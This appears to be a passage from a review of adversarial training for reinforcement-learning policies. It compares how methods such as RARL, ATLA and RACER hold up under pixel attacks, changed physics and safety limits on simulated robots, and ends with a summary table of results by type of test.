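To test Korkmaz's prediction that adversarially trained policies would struggle with new Procgen levels, researchers would need to compare vanilla and adversarially trained policies that learned from the same levels, using their clean return on levels left out of training. The RADIAL policies that Oikarinen and colleagues trained on Procgen would suit this comparison. A high score under pixel attacks on unseen levels would instead show that protection against attacks carries over to those levels. The experiments with a moved goal and a pair of pillars don't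 test the prediction either.

Chen and colleagues tested the performance and safety of five PPO-based methods on more complicated robots, a simulated humanoid that walks and a robot arm that opens a drawer. For safety, they measured how often the humanoid stayed upright when its actions were delayed, and how often the arm stayed within a limit on strain at its joints. A policy trained with domain randomisation opened the drawer in 99.6 per cent of runs but exceeded the strain limit in every one.

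They found that only methods with an explicit safety limit in training kept both performance and safety high on both tasks. ATLA has no such limit, so by this account it fell short on performance or safety on at least one task. Training against an adversary that tries to reduce a robot's reward trains the robot to keep that reward high. It doesn't train the robot to avoid strain or other damage unless the reward counts it.

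### Results by type of test

The table separates what each policy trained against from what it faced in the test. "Helped" and "hurt" mean that the policy did better or worse than one without that training.

| Study | Trained against | Tested under | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Mostly pixel changes inside a perturbation ball | Images with changed content | Little protection; no clear evidence on whether it helped or hurt |
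| Kirdwichai and colleagues | Random vine occlusion (augmentation, no adversary) | Flying pixels | Hurt a standard network; no clear difference for the *REDACT* network |
| *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* | Forces chosen by an adversary | Undisturbed environment | Helped on average in four of five tasks |
| *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* | Forces chosen by an adversary | Changed mass and friction | Helped, but random forces might have done the same |
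| Wu and colleagues | Forces limited when the robot is in danger (RACER) | Newly trained adversary | No clear difference from QARL; no comparable vanilla result |
| Chen and colleagues | False observations, learning from recorded data (ATLA) | Mostly changed physics | Helped slightly |
| Chen and colleagues | False observations, learning by interaction (ATLA, ATLA-SA) | Mostly changed physics | Probably helped, though longer training may explain part of the gain |
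| Chen and colleagues | Forces chosen by an adversary (RARL) | Mostly changed physics | Unclear; the reported gain also includes domain randomisation |
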